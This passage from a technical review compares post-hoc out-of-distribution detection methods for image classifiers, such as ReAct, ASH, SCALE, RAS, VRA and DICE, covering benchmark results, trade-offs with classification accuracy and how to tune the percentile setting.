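The network then computes its logits and energy score as usual. Unlike ReAct, ASH computes a new threshold for each image and needs no training data. With p = 90 on a ResNet-50, ASH-S had an average FPR95 of 22.80% on the ImageNet suite. When Djurisic and colleagues took the threshold from the training data instead, the average FPR95 rose to 54.74%.

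| Method | ResNet-50, average FPR95 | MobileNet-v2, average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 58.41 | 62.39 |
| ReAct | 31.43 | 45.02 |
| ASH-P (p = 60) | 50.32 | 57.15 |
| ASH-B (p = 65) | 22.73 | 35.66 |
| ASH-S (p = 90) | 22.80 | 38.67 |

Pruning alone helps a little, but most of the improvement comes from changing the remaining activations. The exponential in ASH-S also matters. A version that multiplied the remaining activations by Q/Qₚ itself, which only restores their sum to Q, had an FPR95 of 36.72%. Djurisic and colleagues offered some intuitions for why ASH works, such as the removal of redundant detail, but no theory.

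### SCALE: rescaling without pruning

Xu and colleagues separated the two steps of ASH-S and concluded that the scaling helps and the pruning does harm. Their method, SCALE, keeps every activation and multiplies all of them by the factor that ASH-S uses:

hᵢ → hᵢ · exp(Q/Qₚ).

The percentile p now serves only to compute the scaling factor. Every activation grows by this factor, so the predicted label stays the same, apart from any effect of the biases.

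The ratio Q/Qₚ measures how evenly an image's activations are spread. If a few units supply nearly the whole sum, Qₚ is almost as large as Q and the ratio is close to 1. If many units contribute, the ratio is larger. Here are two feature vectors with eight units each, with p = 50, so that four units count towards Qₚ:

| | Even vector | Spiky vector |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.65, 0.55, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 4.5, 0.16, 0.14, 0.12, 0.1, 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 |
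| Q | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Qₚ | 3.05 | 4.92 |
| Q/Qₚ | 1.57 | 1.06 |
| exp(Q/Qₚ) | 4.82 | 2.88 |

Suppose, as in the earlier eight-unit example, that the predicted class has a weight of 1 on every unit. Its logit is then the sum of the activations, and each method changes it as follows:

| Method | Even vector | Spiky vector |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| ReAct (c = 1) | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| ASH-P | 3.05 | 4.92 |
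| ASH-B | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| ASH-S | 14.7 | 14.2 |
| SCALE | 23.2 | 15.0 |

ReAct and SCALE both make the even vector score higher than the spiky one. ReAct cuts off the spiky vector's peak, and SCALE gives the even vector a larger multiplier. If unfamiliar images tend to have spikier features, both methods should help detect them, even though ReAct lowers activations and SCALE raises them.

Pruning works against this because the even vector loses more than a third of its sum, while the spiky vector loses about a twentieth. The scaling in ASH-S only just makes up for the loss. ASH-B leaves both sums unchanged, so it cannot help when all the weights are equal. In a real network the weights differ, and ASH-B stops one very active unit from dominating a logit.

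### The ratio of mean to standard deviation

Xu and colleagues turned this into a condition on the activations. They model an image's activations as a rectified Gaussian, as Sun and colleagues did for familiar images, with mean μ and standard deviation σ before the ReLU. The condition is that familiar images have the larger ratio of mean to standard deviation:

μ_in/σ_in > μ_out/σ_out.

A larger ratio means the activations are more even, so the top few units hold a smaller share of the total. Familiar images have a larger ratio than unfamiliar ones, so pruning removes a larger share of their activations and scaling enlarges their activations more.

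The published proof drops one term and uses an approximation that is poor at the percentiles SCALE needs, but a direct calculation gives the same result. Let g = μ/σ and write p as a fraction, with φ and Φ again the standard normal density and cumulative probability. With many units, and p above the share of activations that are zero,

Q/Qₚ ≈ [g·Φ(g) + φ(g)] / {(1 − p)·[g + C(p)]}, where C(p) = φ(z)/(1 − p) and Φ(z) = p.

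The numerator is the average activation in units of σ, and the denominator is the part of that average that comes from the surviving units. The ratio increases with g throughout this range of p. At p = 0.85, the ratio is 2.26 for g = 0.5 and 2.83 for g = 1, so SCALE would multiply the features by 9.6 and 16.9, respectively.

Xu and colleagues found that SCALE's AUROC rose until p reached about 85% and then fell. Their more plausible explanation is that too few activations are left to give a reliable factor. They also link the fall to a decrease in C(p) at high percentiles, but C(p) as defined keeps increasing, from 1.55 at 85% to 2.06 at 95% and 2.67 at 99%.

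Even if the condition holds for typical images, scaling could still put some pairs in the wrong order, as Wang and Xiao's rule implies.

### Results on OpenOOD v1.5

Xu and colleagues compared the methods on the OpenOOD v1.5 suite with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k. They chose p = 85 for ASH-S and SCALE using the validation set.

| Method | Near-OOD FPR95 | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD AUROC |
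|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 65.67 | 76.02 | 51.47 | 85.23 |
| Energy | 68.56 | 75.89 | 38.40 | 89.47 |
| ReAct | 66.75 | 77.38 | 26.31 | 93.67 |
| ASH-S | 62.03 | 79.63 | 16.86 | 96.47 |
| SCALE | 59.76 | 81.36 | 16.53 | 96.53 |

SCALE did best on all four measures, but it still accepted about 60% of the near-OOD images. ReAct helped much more with far-OOD images than with near-OOD ones, where its FPR95 was slightly worse than MSP's. On SSB-hard, the larger near-OOD set, ReAct accepted 77.57% of the images, the plain energy score 76.54%, and SCALE 67.72%.

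ASH-S and SCALE rescale activations by the same factor, but only ASH-S also prunes them, so comparing the two shows how pruning affects rescaled features. Pruning raised FPR95 by 2.3 points on near-OOD images and by 0.3 points on far-OOD images. On Textures, however, it lowered FPR95 from 11.90% with SCALE to 10.90% with ASH-S.

The effect of pruning without rescaling is less clear. Xu and colleagues found that AUROC fell steadily as they pruned more. But ASH-P, which prunes without rescaling, beat the energy score in all of Djurisic and colleagues' main comparisons, on two ImageNet networks and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Pruning therefore seems to hurt when the features are also rescaled, at least on this ResNet-50, but not in general.

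### Does the condition hold?

In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana measured μ/σ in OpenOOD's four main set-ups. Three use a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-200, and the fourth uses the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k. The condition failed in three of the four set-ups.

They also sorted each image's activations by size and averaged them across images at each rank. On ImageNet-1k, unfamiliar images had higher high activations and lower low ones than familiar images. ReAct and SCALE assume this spiky pattern, so ImageNet-1k presumably meets the condition. With the ResNet-18s, the highest activations tended to be lower for unfamiliar images. Guglielmo and Masana suspect that the pattern depends more on the network than on the dataset.

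Where the condition fails, pruning should separate the two groups better than scaling at most percentiles. Guglielmo and Masana also compared the methods themselves, along with their own method, RAS. Each cell gives average FPR95 and AUROC:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 48.24 / 90.00 | 56.26 / 80.15 | 45.01 / 87.51 | 50.46 / 84.03 |
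| ReAct | 51.12 / 89.31 | 54.93 / 80.52 | 42.10 / 88.13 | 42.46 / 87.15 |
| ASH-P | 52.55 / 89.47 | 55.77 / 80.34 | 43.44 / 88.02 | 46.04 / 85.44 |
| ASH-S | 77.47 / 82.90 | 54.29 / 81.52 | 38.15 / 90.51 | 35.05 / 89.68 |
| SCALE | 71.77 / 85.18 | 54.60 / 81.29 | 38.89 / 90.29 | 34.02 / 90.42 |
| RAS | 40.16 / 90.24 | 52.31 / 82.09 | 36.70 / 89.51 | 40.92 / 86.55 |

The CIFAR-10 results fit the prediction. Scaling raised FPR95 from 48% to 72%, while pruning did much less damage. But on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, SCALE beat both energy and ASH-P even though the condition apparently fails there too. The tuned percentile may have fallen in the range where scaling still has the advantage, or the averages may not reflect how individual images rank. On ImageNet-1k, scaling helped as predicted, but pruning helped as well. The condition is therefore a useful warning that scaling might fail, but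 not a reliable predictor of failure.

AdaSCALE, the later method that chooses the percentile separately for each image, has the same weakness. Its main version lowered FPR95 to 29.95% on ImageNet-1k, better than any method in the table. On CIFAR-10, however, its FPR95 was 65.91%, well above energy's 48.24%. Scaling also has a problem with newer architectures whose activations can be negative, because Q/Qₚ then no longer measures evenness.

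### RAS: the same activations for every image

RAS stands for ranked activation shift. It makes no assumption about whether unfamiliar images have higher or lower activations than familiar ones:

1. Run in-distribution images through the network and sort each image's activations by size.
2. Average the largest activations of all the images, then the second-largest, and so on. This gives a reference profile with one value per rank.
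3. For a new image, replace its largest activation with the first value in the profile, its second-largest with the second value, and so on.
4. Compute the logits and the energy score from the new activations.

If the reference profile for an eight-unit network is the even vector from the earlier example, RAS would replace the 4.5 in the spiky vector with 0.9, the 0.16 with 0.8, and so on down to 0.3. This removes the peak and makes the small activations much larger, but each unit keeps its rank.

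After this step, every image has the same set of activation values, and images differ only in how those values are ordered across the units. The sum of the activations, which GradNorm uses, and Q/Qₚ, which SCALE uses, are therefore the same for every image. Even so, RAS had a lower FPR95 and a higher AUROC than energy in all four set-ups. It has no percentile to tune, whereas the table shows the other methods at their best settings.

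Guglielmo and Masana then split RAS into two parts, one that only lowers activations above the profile and one that only raises activations below it. The table gives the average change in AUROC compared with energy, in percentage points. These figures differ by up to half a point from those in the main comparison.

| Change | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
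| Lowering only | +1.53 | +1.16 | +1.01 | +2.01 |
| Raising only | +0.13 | +0.88 | +1.86 | +2.17 |
| Both | +0.20 | +1.53 | +2.45 | +2.86 |

Lowering high activations and raising low ones each improved detection on average in every set-up, although raising did very little for CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-1k, raising helped about as much as lowering, so lowering can't be the whole explanation. Doing both gave less than the sum of the two gains, and on CIFAR-10 it gave much less than lowering alone.

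RAS made the energy scores of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap less by reducing the spread within each group. On ImageNet-1k, it cut the standard deviation from 4.38 to 3.12 for familiar images and from 2.48 to 1.87 for unfamiliar ones. The gap between the average scores also shrank, but by less, from 4.85 (17.16 for familiar images and 12.31 for unfamiliar ones) to 4.39.

### VRA: cutting at both ends

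ReAct changes only the highest activations, and ASH-P only the lowest. Xu, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *VRA*, asked what the best change would be if one knew how often each activation value z occurs in familiar and unfamiliar images. They looked for a function v(z) that widens the average gap between the two groups without changing familiar activations too much. It minimizes

E_in[(v(z) − z)²] − 2λ·(E_in[v(z)] − E_out[v(z)]),

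where λ sets the balance between the two aims. Since each value of z contributes separately, one can minimize at each value on its own, which gives

v(z) = z + λ·(1 − p_out(z)/p_in(z)).

Here p_in(z) and p_out(z) are the densities of the value z in familiar and unfamiliar images, respectively. The formula raises values that are more common in familiar images and lowers those more common in unfamiliar ones. For ImageNet and several OOD sets, the resulting function lowered very small and very large activations and raised those in between.

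VRA, a simple approximation, sets activations below a lower limit to zero and reduces those above an upper limit to that limit. VRA+ also adds a constant to the activations in between. With ResNet-50 on the ImageNet suite, VRA had an average FPR95 of 25.49% and VRA+ 23.31%, compared with 31.43% for ReAct. Part of the gain may come from giving each unit its own limits. But on CIFAR-10, VRA did better than ReAct even when all units shared the same two limits (19.44% against 26.45%), so zeroing low activations seems to help too.

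Xu, Lian and colleagues also computed v(z) from the OOD test images themselves, which lowered FPR95 on ImageNet to 3.50%. They call this an upper bound on performance. A real detector could not get close to it without examples of the images it is supposed to detect. Like ReAct's theory, the derivation covers only averages, not how individual images rank.

### DICE: removing weights

Sun and Li (2021), in *DICE*, removed weights from the final layer instead of changing the activations. For each weight, DICE measures the average of weight times activation over the training images, which is how much that unit usually adds to the class's logit. It keeps the weights with the largest contributions and sets the rest to zero. In the ImageNet comparison below, 70% of the weights were removed each time:

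| Weights removed | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| None (energy) | 58.41 |
| Random weights | 76.28 |
| Weights closest to zero | 52.81 |
| Weights with the lowest contributions (DICE) | 34.75 |

Removing the weights closest to zero leaves large negative weights in place. Sun and Li think these weights add noise to the logits, which would explain why DICE does better. Combining DICE with ReAct lowered FPR95 further, to 27.25%.

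Sun and Li explain DICE by its effect on variance. A logit is a sum of contributions from many units, and if the contributions are independent, its variance is the sum of their variances. Leaving out units that contribute little on familiar images removes their variance, which can be large on unfamiliar images.

But lower variance alone is not enough. Removing random weights should also reduce the variance of a logit, yet it made detection much worse. DICE reduced the variance while keeping the difference between the logits of familiar and unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-100, the average top logit was 6.67 higher for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones before pruning, and 7.28 to 8.04 higher after it, depending on how many weights DICE removed.

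### Catalyst: statistics from before pooling

In a ResNet, each penultimate feature is the average of one channel over a grid of positions in the image. Averaging discards information about how the channel varies across the image. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, tried to use this information by taking the mean, standard deviation or maximum of each channel before pooling. Catalyst clips each channel's statistic sᵢ at a limit c, adds up the results and multiplies the detection score by the sum:

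S′ = S · Σᵢ min(sᵢ, c).

If sᵢ is the channel mean, it is just the penultimate feature hᵢ. Applied to the energy score, this version of Catalyst is Igoe and colleagues' product of feature norm and energy, apart from the clipping. The table gives average FPR95, with six OOD sets for CIFAR and the four sets of the ImageNet suite:

| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ImageNet-1k, ResNet-50 |
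|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 35.50 | 70.21 | 57.48 |
| SCALE | 21.05 | 48.10 | 21.89 |
| Catalyst, mean | 24.85 | 52.93 | 28.42 |
| Catalyst, maximum | 16.59 | 45.96 | 29.89 |
| Catalyst, mean, with ReAct | 19.88 | 41.93 | 17.02 |
| Catalyst, maximum, with ReAct | 13.19 | 34.66 | 17.64 |

On the CIFAR sets, the maximum did clearly better than the mean, so pooling seems to discard useful information there. On ImageNet-1k with the ResNet-50, the mean did slightly better, so Catalyst's large gain does not depend on information from before pooling. The gain comes from multiplying the score by a measure of feature size.

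SCALE helped on CIFAR-10 in this comparison but did badly there in Guglielmo and Masana's tests. Both used a ResNet-18, though with different training runs and partly different OOD sets, so knowing the architecture is not enough to predict whether scaling will work.

Hassan and colleagues did not use the OpenOOD suite, partly because it leaves out some image sets they consider difficult. As a result, they have no near-OOD results for ImageNet-1k. In their one near-OOD test, telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, Catalyst improved only marginally on SCALE.

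### Which explanation fits best?

Unfamiliar images have abnormally high activations in the ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1k, but not in networks in general. In Guglielmo and Masana's three ResNet-18 set-ups, the highest activations tended to be lower for unfamiliar images, yet ReAct still helped slightly in two of them. Similarly, evenness, the property that SCALE measures, does not fully explain when scaling helps, because scaling also helped in two set-ups where the evenness condition apparently fails.

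A broader explanation is that the sizes of individual activations vary widely between images for reasons unrelated to familiarity, which adds noise to the scores. Which units are most active seems to be a steadier signal. Djurisic and colleagues tested this by pruning 65% of the activations on the ResNet-50 and replacing the rest with random numbers between 0 and 10. Average FPR95 fell from 58.41% to 45.37%. RAS also discards the sizes and keeps only the order of the units, and it improved on energy in all four OpenOOD set-ups. The narrower score spread under RAS, the variance argument for DICE and Zhu and colleagues' explanation of BATS are all consistent with this explanation.

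The sizes of the activations can still be useful. On ImageNet-1k with the ResNet-50, SCALE had a lower FPR95 than RAS (34.02% against 40.92%), probably in part because RAS discards the difference in evenness that SCALE uses. Together, the results suggest that reducing irrelevant variation in the activations helps on most of the networks tested, and that rewarding evenly spread activations adds a separate benefit where unfamiliar images produce spikier ones.

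For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k, rescaling works better than clipping or pruning alone. On another network, SCALE is a safe choice only if you have some unfamiliar images to test it on. Without them, RAS is safer because it did at least as well as the plain energy score in all four set-ups, although its gains are often smaller than SCALE's.

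## How is the clipping limit chosen, and what does it cost in classification accuracy?

ReAct's only setting is the percentile p, which determines the clipping limit c. Lowering the limit removes more abnormal activation, but also removes information the classifier uses to tell its classes apart. Sun and colleagues measured both effects at seven percentiles on their ImageNet-1k ResNet-50. FPR95 and AUROC are averages over the four OOD sets of the ImageNet suite, and all values except c are in percent.

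| p | c | FPR95 | AUROC | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | none | 58.41 | 86.17 | 75.08 |
| 99 | 2.25 | 44.57 | 90.45 | 75.12 |
| 95 | 1.50 | 35.39 | 92.39 | 74.76 |
| 90 | 1.00 | 31.43 | 92.95 | 73.75 |
| 85 | 0.84 | 34.08 | 92.05 | 72.91 |
| 80 | 0.72 | 41.51 | 89.54 | 71.93 |
| 65 | 0.50 | 74.62 | 74.14 | 67.14 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 74.70 | 57.55 | 1.22 |

At p = 99, only 1% of activations on in-distribution data exceed the limit, yet FPR95 falls by almost 14 points, about half of the largest gain in the table. Clean accuracy rises by 0.04 points, or about 20 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which is probably due to chance. At p = 95, ReAct achieves 85% of that largest gain and loses a third of a point of accuracy. Lowering p to 90 reduces FPR95 by another four points and accuracy by a full point. Below p = 90, both detection and accuracy get worse.

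Sun and colleagues chose p = 90 based on FPR95 alone. Someone who also uses the clipped logits to classify inputs might reasonably prefer p = 95.

### What severe clipping destroys

Clipping erases the differences between all activations above c. At p = 10, nine out of ten familiar activations exceed the limit and become exactly 0.06. The clipped feature vector is then nearly the same for every image, and so are the logits:

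fₖ ≈ c · Σᵢ Wₖᵢ + bₖ.

Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the image, so the classifier can hardly distinguish one image from another. Its accuracy is 1.22%, not far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. Nearly constant logits also can't be used to rank images by familiarity, so AUROC drops towards 50%. The little information that remains comes from the tenth of the activations still below the limit.

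Less extreme clipping can also change a label. Suppose one class has a weight of 1 on the first unit, another has a weight of 1.2 on the second unit, and all other weights and biases are zero. Features of (3, 1.5) give logits of 3 and 1.8, so the classifier predicts the first class. With a limit of 2, the logits are 2 and 1.8, and the prediction stays the same. With a limit of 1, they are 1 and 1.2, and the prediction changes to the second class. The classifier originally predicted the first class because its unit was much more active, but a limit of 1 reduces both activations to 1.

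Sun and colleagues' theory can't locate the best limit. It measures how much more clipping lowers the average activation of unfamiliar inputs than that of familiar ones. For the familiar and the "skewed and more variable" activations in the earlier worked example, their formulas give these reductions:

| c | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
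| 0 | 0.54 | 1.18 | 0.64 |

The difference grows as the limit falls and is largest at c = 0, where every activation becomes zero and all images get the same score. Maximizing the difference would therefore produce a detector that ignores its input, so p has to be chosen by measuring how well the scores rank images.

### Accuracy under clipping, pruning and scaling

Xu and colleagues compared clean accuracy across methods on the OpenOOD v1.5 suite, again with a ResNet-50:

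| Method | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Unmodified classifier | 76.18 |
| ReAct | 75.58 |
| ASH-S | 75.51 |
| SCALE | 76.18 |

ReAct's accuracy loss of 0.6 points is between the losses at p = 95 and p = 90 in Sun and colleagues' table. Xu and colleagues write that clipping or pruning activations "invariably" reduces accuracy. The result at p = 99 is a small exception, but accuracy does fall at the settings with the best detection.

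ASH sets an image's lowest activations to zero, and Djurisic and colleagues found that the classifier tolerates this surprisingly well. ASH-P and ASH-S had the same accuracy at each level of pruning:

| Share of activations pruned | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 76.13 |
| 65% | 76.01 |
| 90% | 74.98 |
| 99% | 64.98 |

When 90% of the 2,048 activations are removed, about 205 remain and accuracy falls by 1.15 points. Even with about 20 left, the classifier labels almost two thirds of the images correctly. ReAct at p = 90 does roughly the reverse. It keeps the lower nine tenths of the activations and clips the top tenth to a single value, which lowers accuracy by 1.33 points. The exact values of the top activations and the presence of the lower ones therefore both seem to matter only a little for the label. The comparison is rough, because the two methods set their limits differently.

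ASH-B behaves differently because it gives all surviving activations the same value. Its accuracy is 74.12% at 65% pruning, and it does best between 80% and 90%. With less pruning, it replaces more of the activations with a constant. With no pruning, it sets every activation to the average, which makes the classifier useless for the same reason that ReAct fails at p = 10. When random numbers replaced the surviving activations, accuracy was still 72.16% at 65% pruning and 73.57% at 80%. As with detection, much of the information needed for classification is in which units are most active.

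These losses are small only at the end of the network. When Djurisic and colleagues pruned 90% of the activations in the first of the ResNet-50's four blocks, accuracy fell to 28.57% and detection was poor, with an FPR95 of 93.55%. In the third block, pruning alone left accuracy at 75%, but pruning and then scaling cut it to 5%.

Accuracy figures from different papers are hard to compare. Djurisic and colleagues report that ReAct lowers accuracy from 76.13% to 73.75%, a loss of 2.38 points. However, 76.13% is their own baseline, while 73.75% comes from Sun and colleagues, whose unmodified network scored 75.08%. ReAct therefore lowered accuracy by 1.33 points. In their main results table, Zhang and colleagues list the same ImageNet-1k accuracy, 76.18%, for every post hoc method, including ReAct, ASH and GradNorm. This is evidently the accuracy of the unmodified classifier, so the table doesn't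 show how much each method lowers accuracy.

### Taking the label from the unclipped features

Sun and colleagues avoid the loss of accuracy by using the clipped features only to detect out-of-distribution images. They classify the accepted images with the original features h. The same approach works for ASH, RAS or any other method that changes the penultimate features.

Djurisic and colleagues object to such arrangements, arguing that a detector shouldn't need "a cumbersome parallel setup" for labelling and detection. The extra computation is small. The network computes h only once, and the second set of logits takes 2,048 × 1,000, or about two million, multiplications. A full pass through a ResNet-50 takes about four billion, so the increase is about a twentieth of one percent. It can be smaller still, because the original logits follow from the clipped ones:

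f = f̄ + W(h − h̄),

where h̄ is the clipped feature vector and f̄ the logits computed from it. The difference h − h̄ is zero for every unit below the limit, so at p = 90 only about a tenth of the units need a correction for a typical familiar image.

The rest of the objection is about engineering. Many deployed systems return a single set of logits, so a developer would have to add a second output and make sure that later software reads the right one. Developers may reasonably want to avoid this work, but adding the output doesn't reduce the classifier's accuracy.

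ReAct's clipping step also adds little time to an ordinary forward pass, according to Zhang and colleagues, who timed the detectors on batches of 200 images. They list ASH among the methods that can be far slower, whereas Djurisic and colleagues call its overhead slight. ASH has to find a percentile for each image, while ReAct compares activations with a fixed number. The two groups may disagree about ASH because they programmed the percentile step differently.

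### Can scaling change a label?

SCALE multiplies all activations h by the same positive number, which is certain to keep the logits in the same order only if the final layer has no bias. Xu and colleagues argue that SCALE can't affect accuracy because the order never changes, but their own formula shows that it enlarges Wh and leaves the bias b as it was.

If two classes have Wh = (1.0, 0.9) and b = (0, 0.2), their logits are 1.0 and 1.1, so the classifier picks class 2. If SCALE then multiplies h by exp(1.5), or about 4.48, the logits become 4.48 and 4.03 + 0.2 = 4.23, and the classifier picks class 1.

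More generally, write a for Wh and s for the factor. If class j originally wins, class k overtakes it when

s(aₖ − aⱼ) > bⱼ − bₖ.

This can happen only if class k already had the larger value of Wh and class j won because of its bias. In the example, any factor above 2 changes the label. When no activation is negative, Q/Qₚ is at least 1, so SCALE's factor is at least e, or about 2.72, and the label in the example always changes.

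Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026), in *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, build on SCALE and correctly state that scaling leaves the predicted class unchanged "under the zero-bias assumption". Djurisic and colleagues attribute the equal accuracies of ASH-P and ASH-S to scaling having no effect on the softmax output. That is wrong even without biases, because scaling up the logits keeps the classes in the same order but makes the softmax output more confident.

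In practice the effect seems to be tiny. In Xu and colleagues' table, the accuracy with and without SCALE agrees to two decimal places, so the number of correct predictions on the 45,000 test images changes by fewer than five. This would make sense if the biases are small compared with the differences in Wh. A network with larger biases, such as one trained on classes of very unequal size, could behave differently. LTS, a later method that Kim and colleagues include in their comparisons, avoids the problem by multiplying the logits instead of the features, which scales the biases too.

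### The cost of rejection

A detector that never changes a label still makes the classifier less useful on familiar images, because it rejects some of them. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) says a detector must accept familiar inputs, while the classifier keeps labelling them accurately, and must reject unfamiliar ones. Clean accuracy measures only part of the requirement for familiar inputs, since researchers normally compute it over all familiar images, including those the detector would reject.

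The following counts apply the average FPR95 on the ImageNet suite to a hypothetical 100 familiar and 100 novel images, with the threshold set to accept 95% of the familiar ones. The GradNorm row uses Huang and colleagues' ResNetv2-101, and the other rows use a ResNet-50.

| Method | Familiar accepted | Familiar rejected | Novel accepted | Novel rejected | Novel share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
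| MSP | 95 | 5 | 67 | 33 | 41% |
| Energy | 95 | 5 | 58 | 42 | 38% |
| GradNorm | 95 | 5 | 55 | 45 | 37% |
| ReAct | 95 | 5 | 31 | 69 | 25% |
| ASH-S | 95 | 5 | 23 | 77 | 19% |

Every method rejects five of the 100 familiar images, because the threshold is set to do so. The unmodified classifier labels about 75 of the 100 correctly. If the five rejected images are typical, about four of them would have been labeled correctly, leaving about 71 correct labels. The true loss is probably smaller, because images with low scores tend to be ones the classifier would mislabel anyway. ReAct loses about one more correct label if it also classifies images from the clipped features. Rejection can therefore remove more correct labels than clipping does. This loss also applies to GradNorm, although GradNorm doesn't change clean accuracy.

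In exchange, the detector keeps the novel images it rejects from getting a label that is certain to be wrong. Whether this is worth it depends on how common novel images are. *One Model, Many Behaviors* treats the inputs in deployment as a mixture in which the share of novel ones is unknown. If 1% of 10,000 images are novel, ReAct would reject 495 of the 9,900 familiar images and 69 of the 100 novel ones, so 88% of the images it rejected would be familiar. The detector would be worth using only if accepting a novel image did more than seven times as much harm as rejecting a familiar one.

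A user can move the threshold to accept 99% of familiar images instead of 95%. This would cut false alarms to a fifth, but more novel images would get through. FPR95 can't be used to work out how many more, because it is measured at only one threshold.

### Choosing the percentile without the test images

Computing the limit c from p requires only familiar images, which are usually easy to get. Choosing p is harder because the best value depends on the activations that unfamiliar images produce.

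Sun and colleagues used noise images in place of real OOD images, drawing each pixel value from a normal distribution. They compared the seven percentiles by FPR95 and chose p = 90, which is also the best value in their table for real OOD images. Noise seems to have worked well here because it produces the same kind of irregular activations in this network as real OOD images do. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also uses noise images to choose three settings for a newer detector.

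OpenOOD v1.5 instead reserves real OOD images for tuning and selects the setting with the highest AUROC on them. The tuning images are 1,763 images from OpenImage-O for ImageNet-1k, and 1,000 images from 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet for the CIFAR sets. None of the tuning classes appears in the test sets, but OpenImage-O and Tiny ImageNet also supply test images. The detector is therefore tuned on images that share a source and style with some of the test images, which a real user may not be able to arrange.

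Kim and colleagues use this protocol to search only p = 90, 95 and 99 for ReAct. Any of the three improves detection on Sun and colleagues' ResNet-50.

Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, looked for a way to choose settings using only the classifier's own training data:

1. Hold out some of the training classes at random and train a new copy of the network on the rest.
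2. Treat the held-out classes as OOD, and measure how well the detector separates them from the others at a given setting.
3. Repeat this with other random choices of classes, and find the setting with the best average AUROC.
4. Use that setting with the original network.

They compared this with tuning on noise images and on adversarial images, which are familiar images with small pixel changes that raise the classifier's loss. The table shows AUROC averaged over the OpenOOD test sets, using ResNet-18 for CIFAR and ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1k. ReAct and ASH each have one setting. VRA cuts activations at both ends and has three settings in this version.

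| Detector | Training set | Tuned on noise | Tuned on adversarial images | Tuned on held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 89.8 |
| ReAct | CIFAR-100 | 76.8 | 79.2 | 80.7 |
| ReAct | ImageNet-1k | 87.2 | 85.0 | 86.6 |
| ASH | CIFAR-10 | 77.9 | 81.0 | 79.8 |
| ASH | CIFAR-100 | 79.1 | 79.2 | 79.0 |
| ASH | ImageNet-1k | 87.6 | 88.6 | 88.4 |
| VRA | CIFAR-10 | 74.5 | 89.0 | 89.8 |
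| VRA | CIFAR-100 | 68.7 | 79.1 | 80.8 |
| VRA | ImageNet-1k | 82.3 | 83.2 | 85.2 |

For ReAct on ImageNet-1k, noise was the best of the three, with an AUROC of 77.5% on near-OOD sets and 93.6% on far-OOD sets. Zhang and colleagues got almost the same results, 77.38% and 93.67%, by tuning on real OOD images. This supports Sun and colleagues' original procedure. On CIFAR-100, however, ReAct tuned on noise did worse than the energy score without clipping, which averages about 80% in Zhang and colleagues' results.

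Noise hurt VRA the most, leaving it 15 points behind on CIFAR-10. VRA has three settings to adjust, which gives it more room to fit features of noise that real images don't share. The strength of the noise also has to be chosen, and Mondal and colleagues found that it changed the results considerably.

Tuning on held-out classes never failed badly in these tests. Compared with tuning on OpenOOD's reserved images, it lowered ReAct's AUROC on ImageNet-1k by about one point on the far-OOD sets (92.64% against 93.67%) and did not lower it on the near-OOD sets. VRA's AUROC fell more, by about three points on the far-OOD sets and two and a half on the near-OOD sets. The held-out classes come from the same collection as the familiar ones, so they resemble near-OOD images more than far-OOD ones, which may be why ReAct's AUROC fell only on the far-OOD sets.

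A drawback of this method is the need to train many extra networks. For ImageNet-1k, Mondal and colleagues trained 30, trying six numbers of held-out classes with five random choices of classes for each. A user who has only downloaded a classifier may have neither the training data nor the computing power to do this. Someone who has both could also consider training a classifier with OOD detection in mind.

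Artificial examples are an alternative that is easier to obtain. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* takes 100 familiar examples, mixes pairs from different classes and adds noise. It then tunes its own detector to separate the mixtures from the originals. AutoFOLD deletes the correct class's logit for the same purpose. Both methods need only familiar images, but neither was designed to choose a clipping limit.

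### How tuning on test images inflates results

The simplest way to choose a setting is to try several on the test images and report the best result. Zhang and colleagues list this among the common errors in the field and name ODIN as an example, and Park and colleagues also warn against it. Tuning on the test images inflates results in two ways.

Luck is one reason, because every measured AUROC has a small error and the highest of several has probably been raised by chance. If seven settings were equally good and each measurement had an independent error of about one point, the best would look about 1.3 points better than it was. Real errors are smaller than in this example, and they are partly correlated because all the settings use the same images.

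A setting can also suit one kind of unfamiliar image but not another. In Mondal and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-1k, VRA had an AUROC of 96.03% on Textures when tuned on noise and 86.00% when tuned on adversarial images. On SSB-hard, tuning on adversarial images did better, with 72.61% against 64.44% for noise. Picking the best of the three tuning methods separately for each test set would give an average of 86.3%, but no single method averages more than 85.2%, and tuning only on noise gives 82.3%.

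Luck and overfitting probably explain little of ReAct's original ImageNet result, because Sun and colleagues chose p using noise, and detection in their table is similar at p = 85, 90 and 95. Tuning on the test images can help more when a method has several settings or a different best setting for each dataset. Mondal and colleagues found that the ranking of detectors can change with the images used for tuning, so a lead of a point or two means little unless all the methods were tuned the same way.

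## Do the methods work on other architectures, test sets and kinds of data?

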